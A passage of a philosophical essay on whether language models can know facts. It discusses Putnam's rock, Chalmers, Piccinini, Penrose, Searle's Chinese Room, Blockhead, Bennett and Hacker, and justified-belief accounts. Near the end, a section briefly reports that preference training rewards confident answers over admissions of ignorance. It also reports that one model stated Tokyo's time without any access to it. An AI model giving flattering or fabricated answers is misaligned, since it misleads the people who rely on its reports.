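We can count the rock as being in state *a* whenever its temperature is in one of the four ranges marked A, and in state *b* whenever it is in one of the other three. In these seven minutes the rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. If implementation requires only such a match, the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and any object that is never in the same complete state twice. Putnam thought that every ordinary object meets this condition. If implementing the right automaton of this kind were enough to have a mind, every rock would have a mind.

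One objection is that being in any of four separate temperature ranges isn't a real state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objected that Putnam starts with the automaton's sequence and then divides up the rock's states to fit it. The person who draws up the table therefore does all the computing, and nobody could use the rock to find out what the automaton will do next.

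### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rules cover what would happen as well as what does happen. The rock implements the two-state automaton only if it would go from state *a* to state *b* however it came to be in *a*. The match in the table depended on the weather. If a cloud had covered the sun and kept the rock between 20.3 and 20.4 degrees for an extra minute, *b* would have followed *b*, which the automaton's rules forbid.

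Most interesting computations also respond to inputs, and the rock fails more badly at these. Imagine a two-state automaton that changes state when someone presses a button and otherwise stays as it is. Let tapping the rock count as pressing the button, and suppose someone taps it once a minute from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock again seems to do what the automaton does, but this run tests only two of the automaton's four rules.

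| State and input | What the automaton does | What the rock does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| A, button pressed | Changes to B | Warms into a range marked B |
| B, button pressed | Changes to A | Warms into a range marked A |
| A, button not pressed | Stays in A | Warms into a range marked B anyway |
| B, button not pressed | Stays in B | Warms into a range marked A anyway |

The tapping made no difference to the rock, so the rock does not implement this automaton. A real switch would implement it, because its state depends on whether someone presses the button.

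Chalmers found that some of Putnam's result survives. A rock implements every automaton without inputs if it has a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever the weather, and a dial is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states replace the temperatures. Each further setting of the dial supplies another series of states, which can stand for states of the automaton that were not reached in the actual run. Chalmers thinks that most physical objects contain something that would serve as a clock and a dial. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Like a wind-up toy, they can only follow fixed series of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if events had gone differently.

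Even when automata have inputs, his first definition counts too many systems as implementing them. For example, one machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of everything it receives, it counts as implementing the second, because each possible series of inputs leaves it in a different state, and someone can match each of those states with the right state of the prime tester. On this definition, an enormous table of stored replies, like Blockhead's, might count as implementing the same automaton as a person who gives the same replies.

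Chalmers therefore moved to computations whose states have many separate parts, with rules for how each part depends on the others. A system implements such a computation only if it has a distinct physical region for each part and the regions affect one another as the rules require. Keeping a record no longer helps, because every region would need a record of what had happened in all the others. In a system with three parts, the record would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition still lets in impossibly large record-keeping systems and may wrongly exclude some real computers, because they can move an item of data around in memory as space becomes free.

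By this standard, a neuron and an artificial network can produce the same output without implementing the same computation. A neuron would implement the computation of Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network only if it had parts that corresponded to the network's units and affected one another in the same way.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. He argues that, over a limited time, any open system at least goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program. Chalmers mentions a related worry from Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a currently idle part of a system. This changes what the system would have done in other circumstances but not what is happening in it now, so it seems odd that any conscious experience should disappear.

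This worry applies less to knowledge than to experience. When we say that a woman knows the capital of Texas, we usually mean, in part, that she would answer correctly if asked. A recording that happens to play "Austin" after the question makes the right sounds, but it would have played the same word after a question about Ohio.

If Chalmers is right, Searle's wall is not running WordStar, because its molecules would not have responded to different keystrokes the way the program would. We can still choose which of a system's computations to describe, but not which ones it implements. Chalmers calls this the easy half of the story. Someone who thinks minds depend on computation still has to show that a brain has a mind because of the computations it implements.

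### Mechanisms whose function is to compute

On Chalmers's account, every object implements at least some trivial computation, including storms and rocks. Brains therefore compute, but that does little to support the parity reply, since everything else computes too.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process a signal according to a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the signal, not on what the signal is made of. A rock doesn't compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach is a mechanism with a function, but digestion has to act on the chemicals in food, so a stomach doesn't compute either. An adding machine does compute, because its rule depends only on which digit is in which place, whether the machine uses wheels or voltages.

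The appeal to functions also makes sense of mistakes. If a faulty calculator displays 54 for 7 × 8, then on the mechanistic account it has failed to compute what it was built to compute, whereas on a purely causal account like Chalmers's it has correctly computed some other mathematical function. The mechanistic account also doesn't require anyone to interpret the result, since Piccinini holds that a system can compute without representing anything.

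This gives Piccinini an answer to Searle's question about the brain's user. Searle accepts that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone interprets them as doing so. If parts of the brain have functions as hearts do, and one of those functions is to process signals according to rules of the right kind, then brains compute without a user. A critic can still ask what gives a part its function, and whether that depends on our interests.

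Piccinini and Neal Anderson later proposed a different test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies to a rock in the sun. If a physical state stands for a state of the automaton, we must be able to learn exactly as much about the rest of the computation from one as from the other. If we know that the automaton is in state A, we can infer only that it will go on alternating, with B next. But if we know that the rock is at 20.4 degrees, we can also infer that this is its third time in A, so the rock fails this test too. Anderson and Piccinini argue that many other supposed computers fail it for similar reasons.

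### Neither digital nor analogue

On the mechanistic account, we have to observe neurons to find out whether brains compute. Piccinini thinks brains do compute, because the effect of spikes on other neurons depends on the spikes' rate and timing, and signals in other materials could have the same rate and timing. But he does not think brains compute the way a laptop does.

Piccinini and Bahar (2013) argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue. A digital computer works on strings of digits, which are states that the machine can normally distinguish from one another without ambiguity. An analogue computer works on continuously varying quantities, which can be measured only within a margin of error, according to BSPS's *Physical Computation*, a review of Piccinini's account.

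Each spike in a living neuron resembles a digit in that it either happens or does not, but it can come at any moment, and firing rates vary by degrees. The timing of inputs helps determine whether a cell fires, so a list that gives only the order of spikes leaves out timing that affects the result. A digital computer can simulate the neuron by dividing time into very short steps, but this does not show that the neuron itself works on digits. Spike trains are not analogue signals either, because they consist of separate spikes and do not vary smoothly. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is a distinct kind of computation and needs its own mathematics.

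Piccinini allows in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that there may be exceptions. He also agrees with Corey Maley that the brain is an analogue computer, as Maley defines the term, so part of their dispute is about words. They disagree more seriously about the mechanistic account of computation. Maley attacks its requirement that a computation should not depend on its material in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*.

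If Piccinini and Bahar are right, defenders of language models can say that brains compute, but not that they compute the way chips do. A critic could then revise the arithmetic objection and claim that only digital computation rules out knowledge. This version is harder to answer by pointing to brains, but the critic would have to explain why the form of a system's signals should affect whether it knows the capital of Texas.

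### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Most people who deny that brains are computers accept that a computer could simulate a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose denies even this. He argues that human thought does things no computer program can do, and he bases the argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and exact rules for proving statements from them. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that is true but that the system cannot prove.

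Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two separate arguments in Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* and thinks that most readers have overlooked the more interesting one. One version, which *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* takes from an encyclopedia, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F together with the assumption that I am F.
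3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. So I can know something that F′ can't prove, and F does not capture my reasoning after all.

The standard reply is that we don't know that our reasoning is sound. Mathematicians make mistakes, and some systems of axioms have turned out to be inconsistent. Without knowing that our reasoning is sound, we can prove only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. Gödel thought that his theorem did not rule out a machine with the same mathematical abilities as people. Few logicians now accept the argument. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls it "a thoroughly dead horse", but distinguishes it from Penrose's speculation with Stuart Hameroff that the brain is a quantum computer.

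The argument would also be an odd basis for saying that language models know nothing. Even if it were sound, it would concern an unusual kind of mathematical insight, which people don't need in order to know that Austin is the capital of Texas.

### Recent claims about cognition and about consciousness

Some recent writers who deny that brains are computers are discussing reasoning and planning, while others are discussing conscious experience. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, an essay he has circulated since early 2025, is about cognition. He argues that the evidence about neurons rules out Jerry Fodor's theory that we think in a language-like code, which the brain processes much as a digital computer processes data. A popular argument against that theory is that computers do one thing at a time while brains do many. Piccinini rejects this argument because the circuits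 of an ordinary computer also do many things at once. He still holds that brains compute, so his essay does not support the claim that they don't.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is mainly concerned with consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that the right computations are enough to make a system conscious, and suggests that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. One of his reasons is that a brain has no clear division between software and hardware, since a neuron's activity changes its structure. He made a similar case for a general audience in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026). In *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru still describe brains as computing, but argue that biological computation is inseparable from its material and its use of energy.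 They too conclude that there is reason to doubt that digital machines are conscious.

Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and does not argue that machines cannot be intelligent. Someone could therefore accept his view of consciousness and still think that a language model knows facts. A sceptic who used his view to argue that models know nothing would also have to assume that only conscious beings can know anything.

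Searle's lecture is aimed at the theory that cognition is computation, but his last argument shows how easily the subject can shift to conscious experience. He considers someone who sees a car coming. A computer model of vision, he says, ends with a sentence such as "There is a car coming toward me", while the brain produces a conscious visual experience. This is a good reason to think that the model leaves out the experience, but a weaker reason to think that it leaves out the knowledge that a car is coming, because a person can have that knowledge from a shouted warning without seeing the car.

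### What a sceptic gains by denying that brains compute

If brains do not compute, one form of the parity reply fails, because defenders of language models can no longer cite brains as proof that a system that computes can also know things. The other form holds that a complete low-level description of a system doesn't exclude a mental one. It is unaffected because it doesn't assume that brains compute.

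The arithmetic objection also needs more support than a difference between brains and computers. If brains know things without computing, then computing isn't necessary for knowing, but that doesn't show that a system can't know things by computing, just as the way birds fly doesn't show that an aircraft needs feathers.

Sceptics would have to say what brains do besides computing and show that knowing depends on it. They might point to metabolism, growth or the chemistry of synapses. But they would need evidence that the chemistry itself, for example, matters to knowing, and not just the connection strengths it maintains, which another material might also maintain.

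## Whether parts that understand nothing can make up a whole that understands

People know that Austin is the capital of Texas, although no single neuron in their brains knows it. This is true whether or not brains compute, and it counts against the argument that a language model understands nothing because no multiplication inside it understands anything.

Reasoning from parts to wholes works for some properties and fails for others. If no tile in a floor has any red in it, the floor has no red in it either. But a house keeps out the rain even though no single brick does. A critic who argues that a whole can't understand because none of its parts do must therefore also assume that understanding is more like redness than like keeping out the rain.

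### Leibniz's mill

The philosopher Leibniz asked readers of *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714, to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk in as if into a mill. He thought the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning one without parts, and that no machine could have it.

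Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is unclear how the mill argument works. Some readers think it depends on what the visitor to the mill can't explain. If so, it is weak, because a visitor to an enlarged pocket calculator would see electric charge moving about but no sign of multiplication, unless someone told them how the charges stood for digits.

Others think Leibniz's mill argument depends on the unity of the perceiver. Leibniz defined perception as a state that represents many things in one simple substance. When a woman sees a friend wave and hears him shout, the same woman does both. If one part of a machine registered the wave and another the shout, no part would have registered both. Leibniz also held that whatever is in a composite thing can come only from its simple ingredients. If he meant that arranging parts can never produce a new kind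 of property, he supplied the argument's missing premise, but houses seem to be a counterexample, because a house can keep out the rain even though none of its parts could do so alone. He could answer that keeping out the rain is just a matter of shapes and motions and perception isn't, but that answer assumes what the mill argument was supposed to prove.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* presents the mill argument as directed at brains as well as machines. Leibniz could therefore accept the parity reply's comparison and say that neither a brain nor a computer knows anything, because people know things through an immaterial soul. A critic who uses the argument against language models but not against people must also accept something like an immaterial soul.

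### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He agreed that people are machines that think, and his argument didn't depend on their having souls. His example was Roger Schank's program for answering questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

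Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when given others, and he can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and his replies answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those. Searle argues that he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so the computer wouldn't either.

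Searle argues that someone in a room could carry out all the steps of any program and still understand nothing, which is different from arguing that each step is mindless. The program could even be a language model, with its weights in the rule book. At one multiplication a second, and roughly one for each weight, the person would need nearly 13,000 years to produce a single token with Llama 3.1 405B. This doesn't refute Searle, because he only needs the case to be possible in principle, but it is a reason to be wary of our intuitions about what such a room could or couldn't understand.

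### The systems reply

The best-known answer to Searle, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The man is one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle replies by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the calculations in his head, so he can even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

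The inference from whole to part can also fail. A laptop with plenty of free memory can run a software copy of an old calculator whose memory is full, so the calculator has a property that the laptop lacks. Similarly, a system that understood Chinese could perhaps exist inside a man who didn't.

Searle considers a version of this idea in which the man has one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replies that the two are not remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it follows a program that gives the right answers to questions, and whether that is enough is the point he disputes. He adds that his stomach also processes information under some description, so by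 this standard it would understand things too. A defender of the idea could answer that no ordinary description of a stomach includes answering questions about restaurants. Searle thinks this difference between the stomach and the subsystem lies only in how outsiders interpret them, a view he extended to all computation in 1990.

To conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese, Searle needs the premise that following a program never gives symbols a meaning. He holds that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", but the man's ignorance can't prove this if the man is not the only candidate for understanding Chinese. Showing that there is another candidate is enough to block Searle's conclusion, but claiming that the system does understand Chinese requires the much stronger premise that running the right program is enough for understanding. Searle is right that people who make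 this claim can't simply assume that premise.

### Water pipes in place of neurons

The brain simulator reply, which Searle attributes to people at Berkeley and MIT, is an earlier argument similar to the parity reply. Suppose the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions, instead of using stored facts about restaurants. Supporters of the reply ask whether we could deny that this machine understands the story without also denying that the speaker does.

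Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for supporters of strong AI to propose, since they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with water pipes. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in his English instructions which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and once the man has turned the right valves, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone thinks that the man and the pipes understand it together, Searle responds as he did earlier, by having the man go through all the neuron firings in his imagination.

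Searle concludes that the simulation copies the wrong thing, because it reproduces the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He doesn't claim that only neurons have this power. Martians made of different stuff might have it, just as a chemical other than chlorophyll might be able to carry out photosynthesis, and he thinks we would have to investigate to find out. But he doesn't identify the causal properties that matter, so his account gives no way to check whether a given material has them.

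The example also depends less on the man than it seems to. We could remove him and let the water pressure in some pipes open the valves in others, much as the activity of some neurons makes others fire. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of causes in the speaker's brain, though not its chemistry, and nobody in the system would be following rules without understanding them. Searle could still say that plumbing obviously doesn't understand Chinese, but that impression is weak evidence, because a visitor walking around inside an enlarged brain might think the same about neurons.

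Searle's conclusion is also narrower than the arithmetic objection. He accepts that people think and that, under some description, they run any number of programs. So on his view, correctly describing a system as running a program doesn't show that it understands nothing. He denies only that running the program could be enough for understanding. He concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing because, apart from the program, he sees nothing in it that might produce understanding.

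### Breaking an ability into simpler ones

Searle's opponents still have to explain how understanding could come from parts that lack it. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a general method, which William Lycan developed further in the 1980s. It divides an ability, such as answering questions about the hamburger story, into easier jobs: recognising the words, recalling what happens in restaurants, working out what probably happened in this one, and composing an answer. We can imagine giving each job to a homunculus, a small agent inside the system.

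Explanations of this kind are circular if the small agent is as clever as the person. Someone who explains seeing by an inner viewer still has to explain how the inner viewer sees. Dennett avoided this by requiring each agent to be less capable than the one whose work it helps to explain. We then divide each agent's job again, until the remaining jobs are simple enough for a mechanism to do. Multiplying 3 by 5, for example, can be divided in this way.

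| Job | How simpler jobs accomplish it |
|---|---|
| Multiply 3 by 5 | Start at 0 and add 5 three times |
| Add two binary numbers | Add the digits column by column from the right, and carry |
| Add two binary digits | Write 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and carry 1 if both are |
| Detect "exactly one" or "both" | Connect a few McCulloch–Pitts units, each of which fires when enough of its inputs are active |

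A unit in the last row can't multiply, add or even recognise a number, but the whole arrangement can multiply, and each row explains the one above it.

Lycan compared a person to a large organisation whose departments contain smaller departments. He stressed that there are many levels, and that what counts as a job at one level counts as a mechanism at the level above. For example, adding is a job for some units and part of the mechanism for multiplying. If he is right, no single boundary separates mind from machinery.

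But multiplying suits this treatment unusually well, because anything that reliably gives the right products for the right reasons can multiply. Searle could reply that his man might do every small job in the hamburger case and still not understand the story. Dennett and Lycan would answer that once we have explained everything that someone who understands the story can do, no understanding is left to explain. This answer depends on treating understanding as a set of abilities. Anyone who thinks that understanding also involves a conscious grasp of meaning will say that such a table leaves this out, however many rows it has.

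### Blockhead's table of replies

Analyzing an ability into its parts can also count against calling a system intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He argues that Blockhead, an imagined machine with a stored reply to every remark, would have this capacity but no intelligence.

English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's replies make sense. To give the machine a particular personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge responds,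 the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks on each turn, the machine would need 10³⁰ stored replies for the tenth turn alone. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. He says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers would already have thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other.

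Blockhead's parts understand nothing, but a person's neurons don't either, so this can't be why Blockhead fails to understand. It fails because it only finds matching text and prints the next line. It doesn't work anything out at any level, or apply anything from one case to another. Block's example therefore doesn't help critics who object only that a language model's smallest steps are mindless.

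Block doesn't require intelligent beings to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds use very different methods. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thinks that a machine people had equipped to learn and solve problems could be intelligent, and that the intelligence would be its own rather than its makers'. Searle, by contrast, rules out understanding by program alone, however the program works. Block admits that he can't say exactly how rich a system's processing must be, or in what way, for the system to be intelligent.

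*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example no longer shows that two systems could behave alike in every respect and differ in intelligence. Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, so it doesn't settle whether Blockhead might still know some facts.

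### Whether a brain can know anything

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that many people on both sides start from the mistaken idea that a brain can know, believe or think something. They argue that this makes no sense, because only the whole person does these things. They call crediting a part with what only the whole can do the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) give the example of an aeroplane, which flies although its engines do not. According to Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, they regard the misattribution as a source of fallacious arguments, not as a fallacy in itself.

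Their case rests on the view that knowledge is a complex set of abilities. An animal that knows something can act and respond in ways that an ignorant one can't. The animal, not its brain, moves closer to see better or looks under the hedge. Bennett and Hacker accept that the brain is the vehicle of these abilities, in the sense that the animal would lack them without the right neural structures, but they deny that the brain itself has or exercises them.

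If they are right, "no multiplication understands" is as poor a reason to deny that a model understands as "no engine flies" is to deny that aeroplanes fly. But defenders of language models also couldn't say that brains compute and know things. They would have to say instead that people know things, even if equations could describe every cell in a person's body. The parity reply still works, but it then compares a language model with a whole person rather than a brain.

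Bennett and Hacker also deny that computers know anything. In their view, crediting a computer with thought is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because a computer is a whole. They compare computers to filing cabinets, which store information without remembering it, and to slide rules, which give the results of calculations without calculating. To calculate literally, they say, one has to grasp concepts, know the rules one is following and understand the operations. On this view a language model doesn't literally do arithmetic, so critics who rely on Bennett and Hacker can't also rely on the first premise of the arithmetic objection as it stands.

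Dennett accepted part of Bennett and Hacker's case. In an earlier discussion of the Chinese Room he had written, "I understand English, my brain doesn't." In 1969 he had distinguished explanations of what a person does from "sub-personal" explanations of what goes on inside them. Hornsby (2000) notes in *Personal and sub-personal* that he later stopped treating the personal level as truly independent. He still defended attributing weaker versions of mental abilities to parts of the brain, which his theory of homunculi requires. As Bennett and Hacker quote him, a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. Dennett thought that parts of brains really do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that describing them this way had helped scientists form hypotheses.

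Bennett and Hacker reply that what the child does justifies the description. She says that Daddy is a doctor, and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. No part of a brain can assert anything, answer a question or look under the sofa for the cat. They joke that brains are "sort of oceans" in the same sense, since they have waves. The joke is a little unfair, because nobody learns anything about brains by treating them as oceans, whereas Dennett claimed that his descriptions led to testable ideas. But his method doesn't need the mental words. In the multiplication table, saying that a unit "fires when both inputs are active" explains the carrying without suggesting that the unit sort of believes something.

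Their test is also less decisive against today's chatbots than against parts of brains. A chatbot can't look under a sofa, but it produces answers to questions and can produce corrections when someone points out a mistake. Bennett and Hacker could say that producing a sentence is not the same as asserting it, but they would need an argument beyond the comparison with slide rules, which don't produce sentences.

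Searle disagreed with Bennett and Hacker for other reasons, again according to their account of his reply. He held that a brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person, so saying that it thinks involves no part-whole mistake. If it did, he argued, we could correct the mistake by saying that the whole body thinks, and nobody talks that way. Bennett and Hacker answer that the whole in question is the human being, who has a brain just as they have arms and legs. They also object to his suggestion that people are embodied brains, because if that were strictly true, Searle would weigh three pounds and be seven inches tall.

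Searle also compared consciousness to digestion, which happens in the stomach. But where a process happens doesn't settle what we should say is doing it, since we can still say that the person digests the meal. The disagreement over whether the knower is a person or a brain matters less to the parity reply than it seems, because either way the knower's cells don't know what it knows.

### What counts as the whole model

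A language model lacks the fairly clear boundary that a person has, so anyone who says that the whole system understands has to say which system they mean. It could be the weights, one run of the model, or the assistant that a company offers to the public.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are a file of about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per number, and on a disk they do nothing. A sleeping woman isn't using her knowledge of Texas either, but she will answer if someone wakes her and asks, whereas the file can't answer until someone supplies a program and a computer to run it. In Bennett and Hacker's terms, the weights seem closer to the vehicle of an ability than to something that has the ability.

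A run could mean the calculation of a single token, but most answers take more than one token, so a whole conversation is a more plausible candidate. It includes the text so far as well as the weights. If a user mentions that her parcel is in the shed, the model can use this later in the same conversation, but not in the thousands of other conversations running on the same weights at that moment. If each conversation is a knower, there are thousands of them at once, and they share what training put into the weights but not what their users have told them.

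The assistant also differs from the base model, which is Millière and Buckner's term for a model after pretraining alone. Given the start of a quiz that a careless pupil has filled in, a base model might well continue with "Dallas", because such a pupil might write that. This makes it hard to tell from a base model's outputs which claims it takes to be true. Later training makes the answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, and the company may also add standing instructions and tools such as web search.

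| Candidate | The capital of Texas | Where this user's parcel is | Today's weather in Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training has shaped them to favour "Austin" | Nothing | Nothing |
| One conversation | Can answer | Can answer, if the user has mentioned it | Can't answer, unless someone has mentioned it |
| Assistant with web search | Can answer | Can answer in that conversation, or later if it saves notes | Can look it up |

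For a fact like the capital of Texas, the running assistant seems the closest counterpart to a person, because it can answer when asked and tends to give the same answer each time. But if a company replaces the weights and keeps the assistant's name, it is unclear whether the same thing has learned something new or a different thing has taken its place. A critic might say that something with such loose boundaries can't know anything. Yet we say that a bank knows a customer's address without first deciding whether the bank includes its computers. The critic can reply that only the bank's employees really know it.

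## What counts as knowing, and whether the mechanism matters

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it takes to know that Austin is the capital of Texas. On several accounts, facts about how a system works can show that it doesn't know something we thought it knew, but none of the main accounts has a condition about whether the system works by arithmetic.

### True belief with a good reason

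On the traditional account, someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. It is true that Austin is the capital of Texas, so whether a model knows this depends on whether it believes it and is justified in doing so.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) count a model as believing a statement if it gives that statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. A model that gives "Austin" a probability of 0.867 and "Dallas" 0.117 passes easily. But one sentence is a poor test because, as they point out, a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". We would hesitate to say that a person who gave both answers had a belief about what Germany's capital is.

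For justification, they suggest that a model might give a rationale for its answer, or that researchers might trace the answer to training texts that state the fact. A rationale given after an answer may not describe how the model reached it. And a person can know the capital of France without remembering where they learned it. Training texts seem closer to the books and teachers that justify most people's beliefs about capitals.

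In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can still fall short of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues use a later example from Roderick Chisholm, in which John sees a dog that looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep is there, but John can't see it. He has a good reason for his belief but is right by luck, so most philosophers say he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field.

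The same can happen to a language model. Suppose an assistant with web search looks up a library's opening time and finds an old page that gives nine o'clock. The library moved to ten last year but went back to nine this morning, so the answer is correct. If John doesn't know about the sheep, the assistant doesn't know when the library opens. The reason lies in how the assistant got its answer, because the page it relied on was out of date. The model would have done the same multiplication and addition if the page had been current.

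### Reliable processes and the aim of getting things right

In the 1970s Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to be able to give reasons. If a model has beliefs and almost always gets state capitals right, a reliabilist has little reason to deny that it knows them.

It is hard to say which process we should assess for reliability. "Predicting the next token" produces both correct answers about capitals and invented book titles, so its reliability varies by topic. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects people too, since "remembering" covers both your own name and a phone number you heard once.

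A more detailed description of the mechanism can help determine whether a model knows something. Suppose a model correctly says that the capital of Georgia is Atlanta. It might have learned that fact, or it might name the largest city in whatever state the user mentions. That shortcut is unreliable, because only about a third of the 50 state capitals are their state's largest city. For Texas, it would give Houston instead of Austin. If researchers found that the model used the shortcut, a reliabilist would stop crediting it with knowing Georgia's capital, but wouldn't do so just because the model does arithmetic.

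Some philosophers think that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. Many readers feel that Norman doesn't know this, because he has no more reason to trust the belief than to trust a hunch. A critic could say that a language model is in Norman's position. A defender could answer that a small child knows where her shoes are without any view about whether her memory is reliable.

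Linda Zagzebski's virtue account adds that a person must reach the truth because they were aiming at it in an intellectually responsible way. John doesn't meet this condition, because his careful looking didn't lead him to the real sheep. Fierro and colleagues adapt the account to models by requiring that only truthfulness motivates the belief. *The Polite Liar* gives a reason to doubt that models meet this requirement. People who compare responses during preference training tend to favour confident, complete answers over admissions of ignorance, so the training rewards answers that satisfy people, whether or not the answers are true. But later training on problems with checkable answers does reward correctness, so we can't infer a single aim from the training of a model that has been through both. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might look inside the model for different mechanisms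 of recalling and guessing.

### Whether the answer carries information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by the corresponding information. In his account, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and lower without it.

*The Polite Liar* describes a commercial model that, in October 2024, gave a user the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. When the user challenged this, the model replied that it had no access to the time. Even if the answer had happened to be right, it would have carried no information about the time, because nothing connected it to the clocks in Tokyo.

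The model's answer "Austin", by contrast, results from Austin being the capital of Texas. People wrote that it is, their texts shaped the model's weights, and the weights produce the answer. If Texans had chosen Houston when they voted on the question in 1872, the texts and the answer would have been different. All the arithmetic between the texts and the answer is part of how the information gets from one to the other.

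Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 is harder to meet. If 98 per cent of a model's confident answers about capitals are right, an answer from it falls short. Dretske was strict because errors accumulate as information is passed along. If ten people relayed a message, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of repeating it correctly, the chance that they all did so would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. So if 0.98 were enough for knowledge, someone at the end of a chain of knowers might not know.

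If this standard allowed no exceptions, most human knowledge would fail it too, since even atlases contain misprints. Dretske replied that only relevant possibilities count, so a remote chance of a misprint doesn't stop a reader from knowing. A defender of language models can say the same about capitals, which models rarely get wrong. But models have often invented the titles of obscure articles, so a mistake there is not a remote possibility. On this account, a model might know a country's capital but not know an obscure article's title, even when it gets the title right.

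Knowing still requires a belief. Dretske did not think that a voltmeter knows the voltage, although its needle carries that information.

### Belief as a good explanation of behaviour

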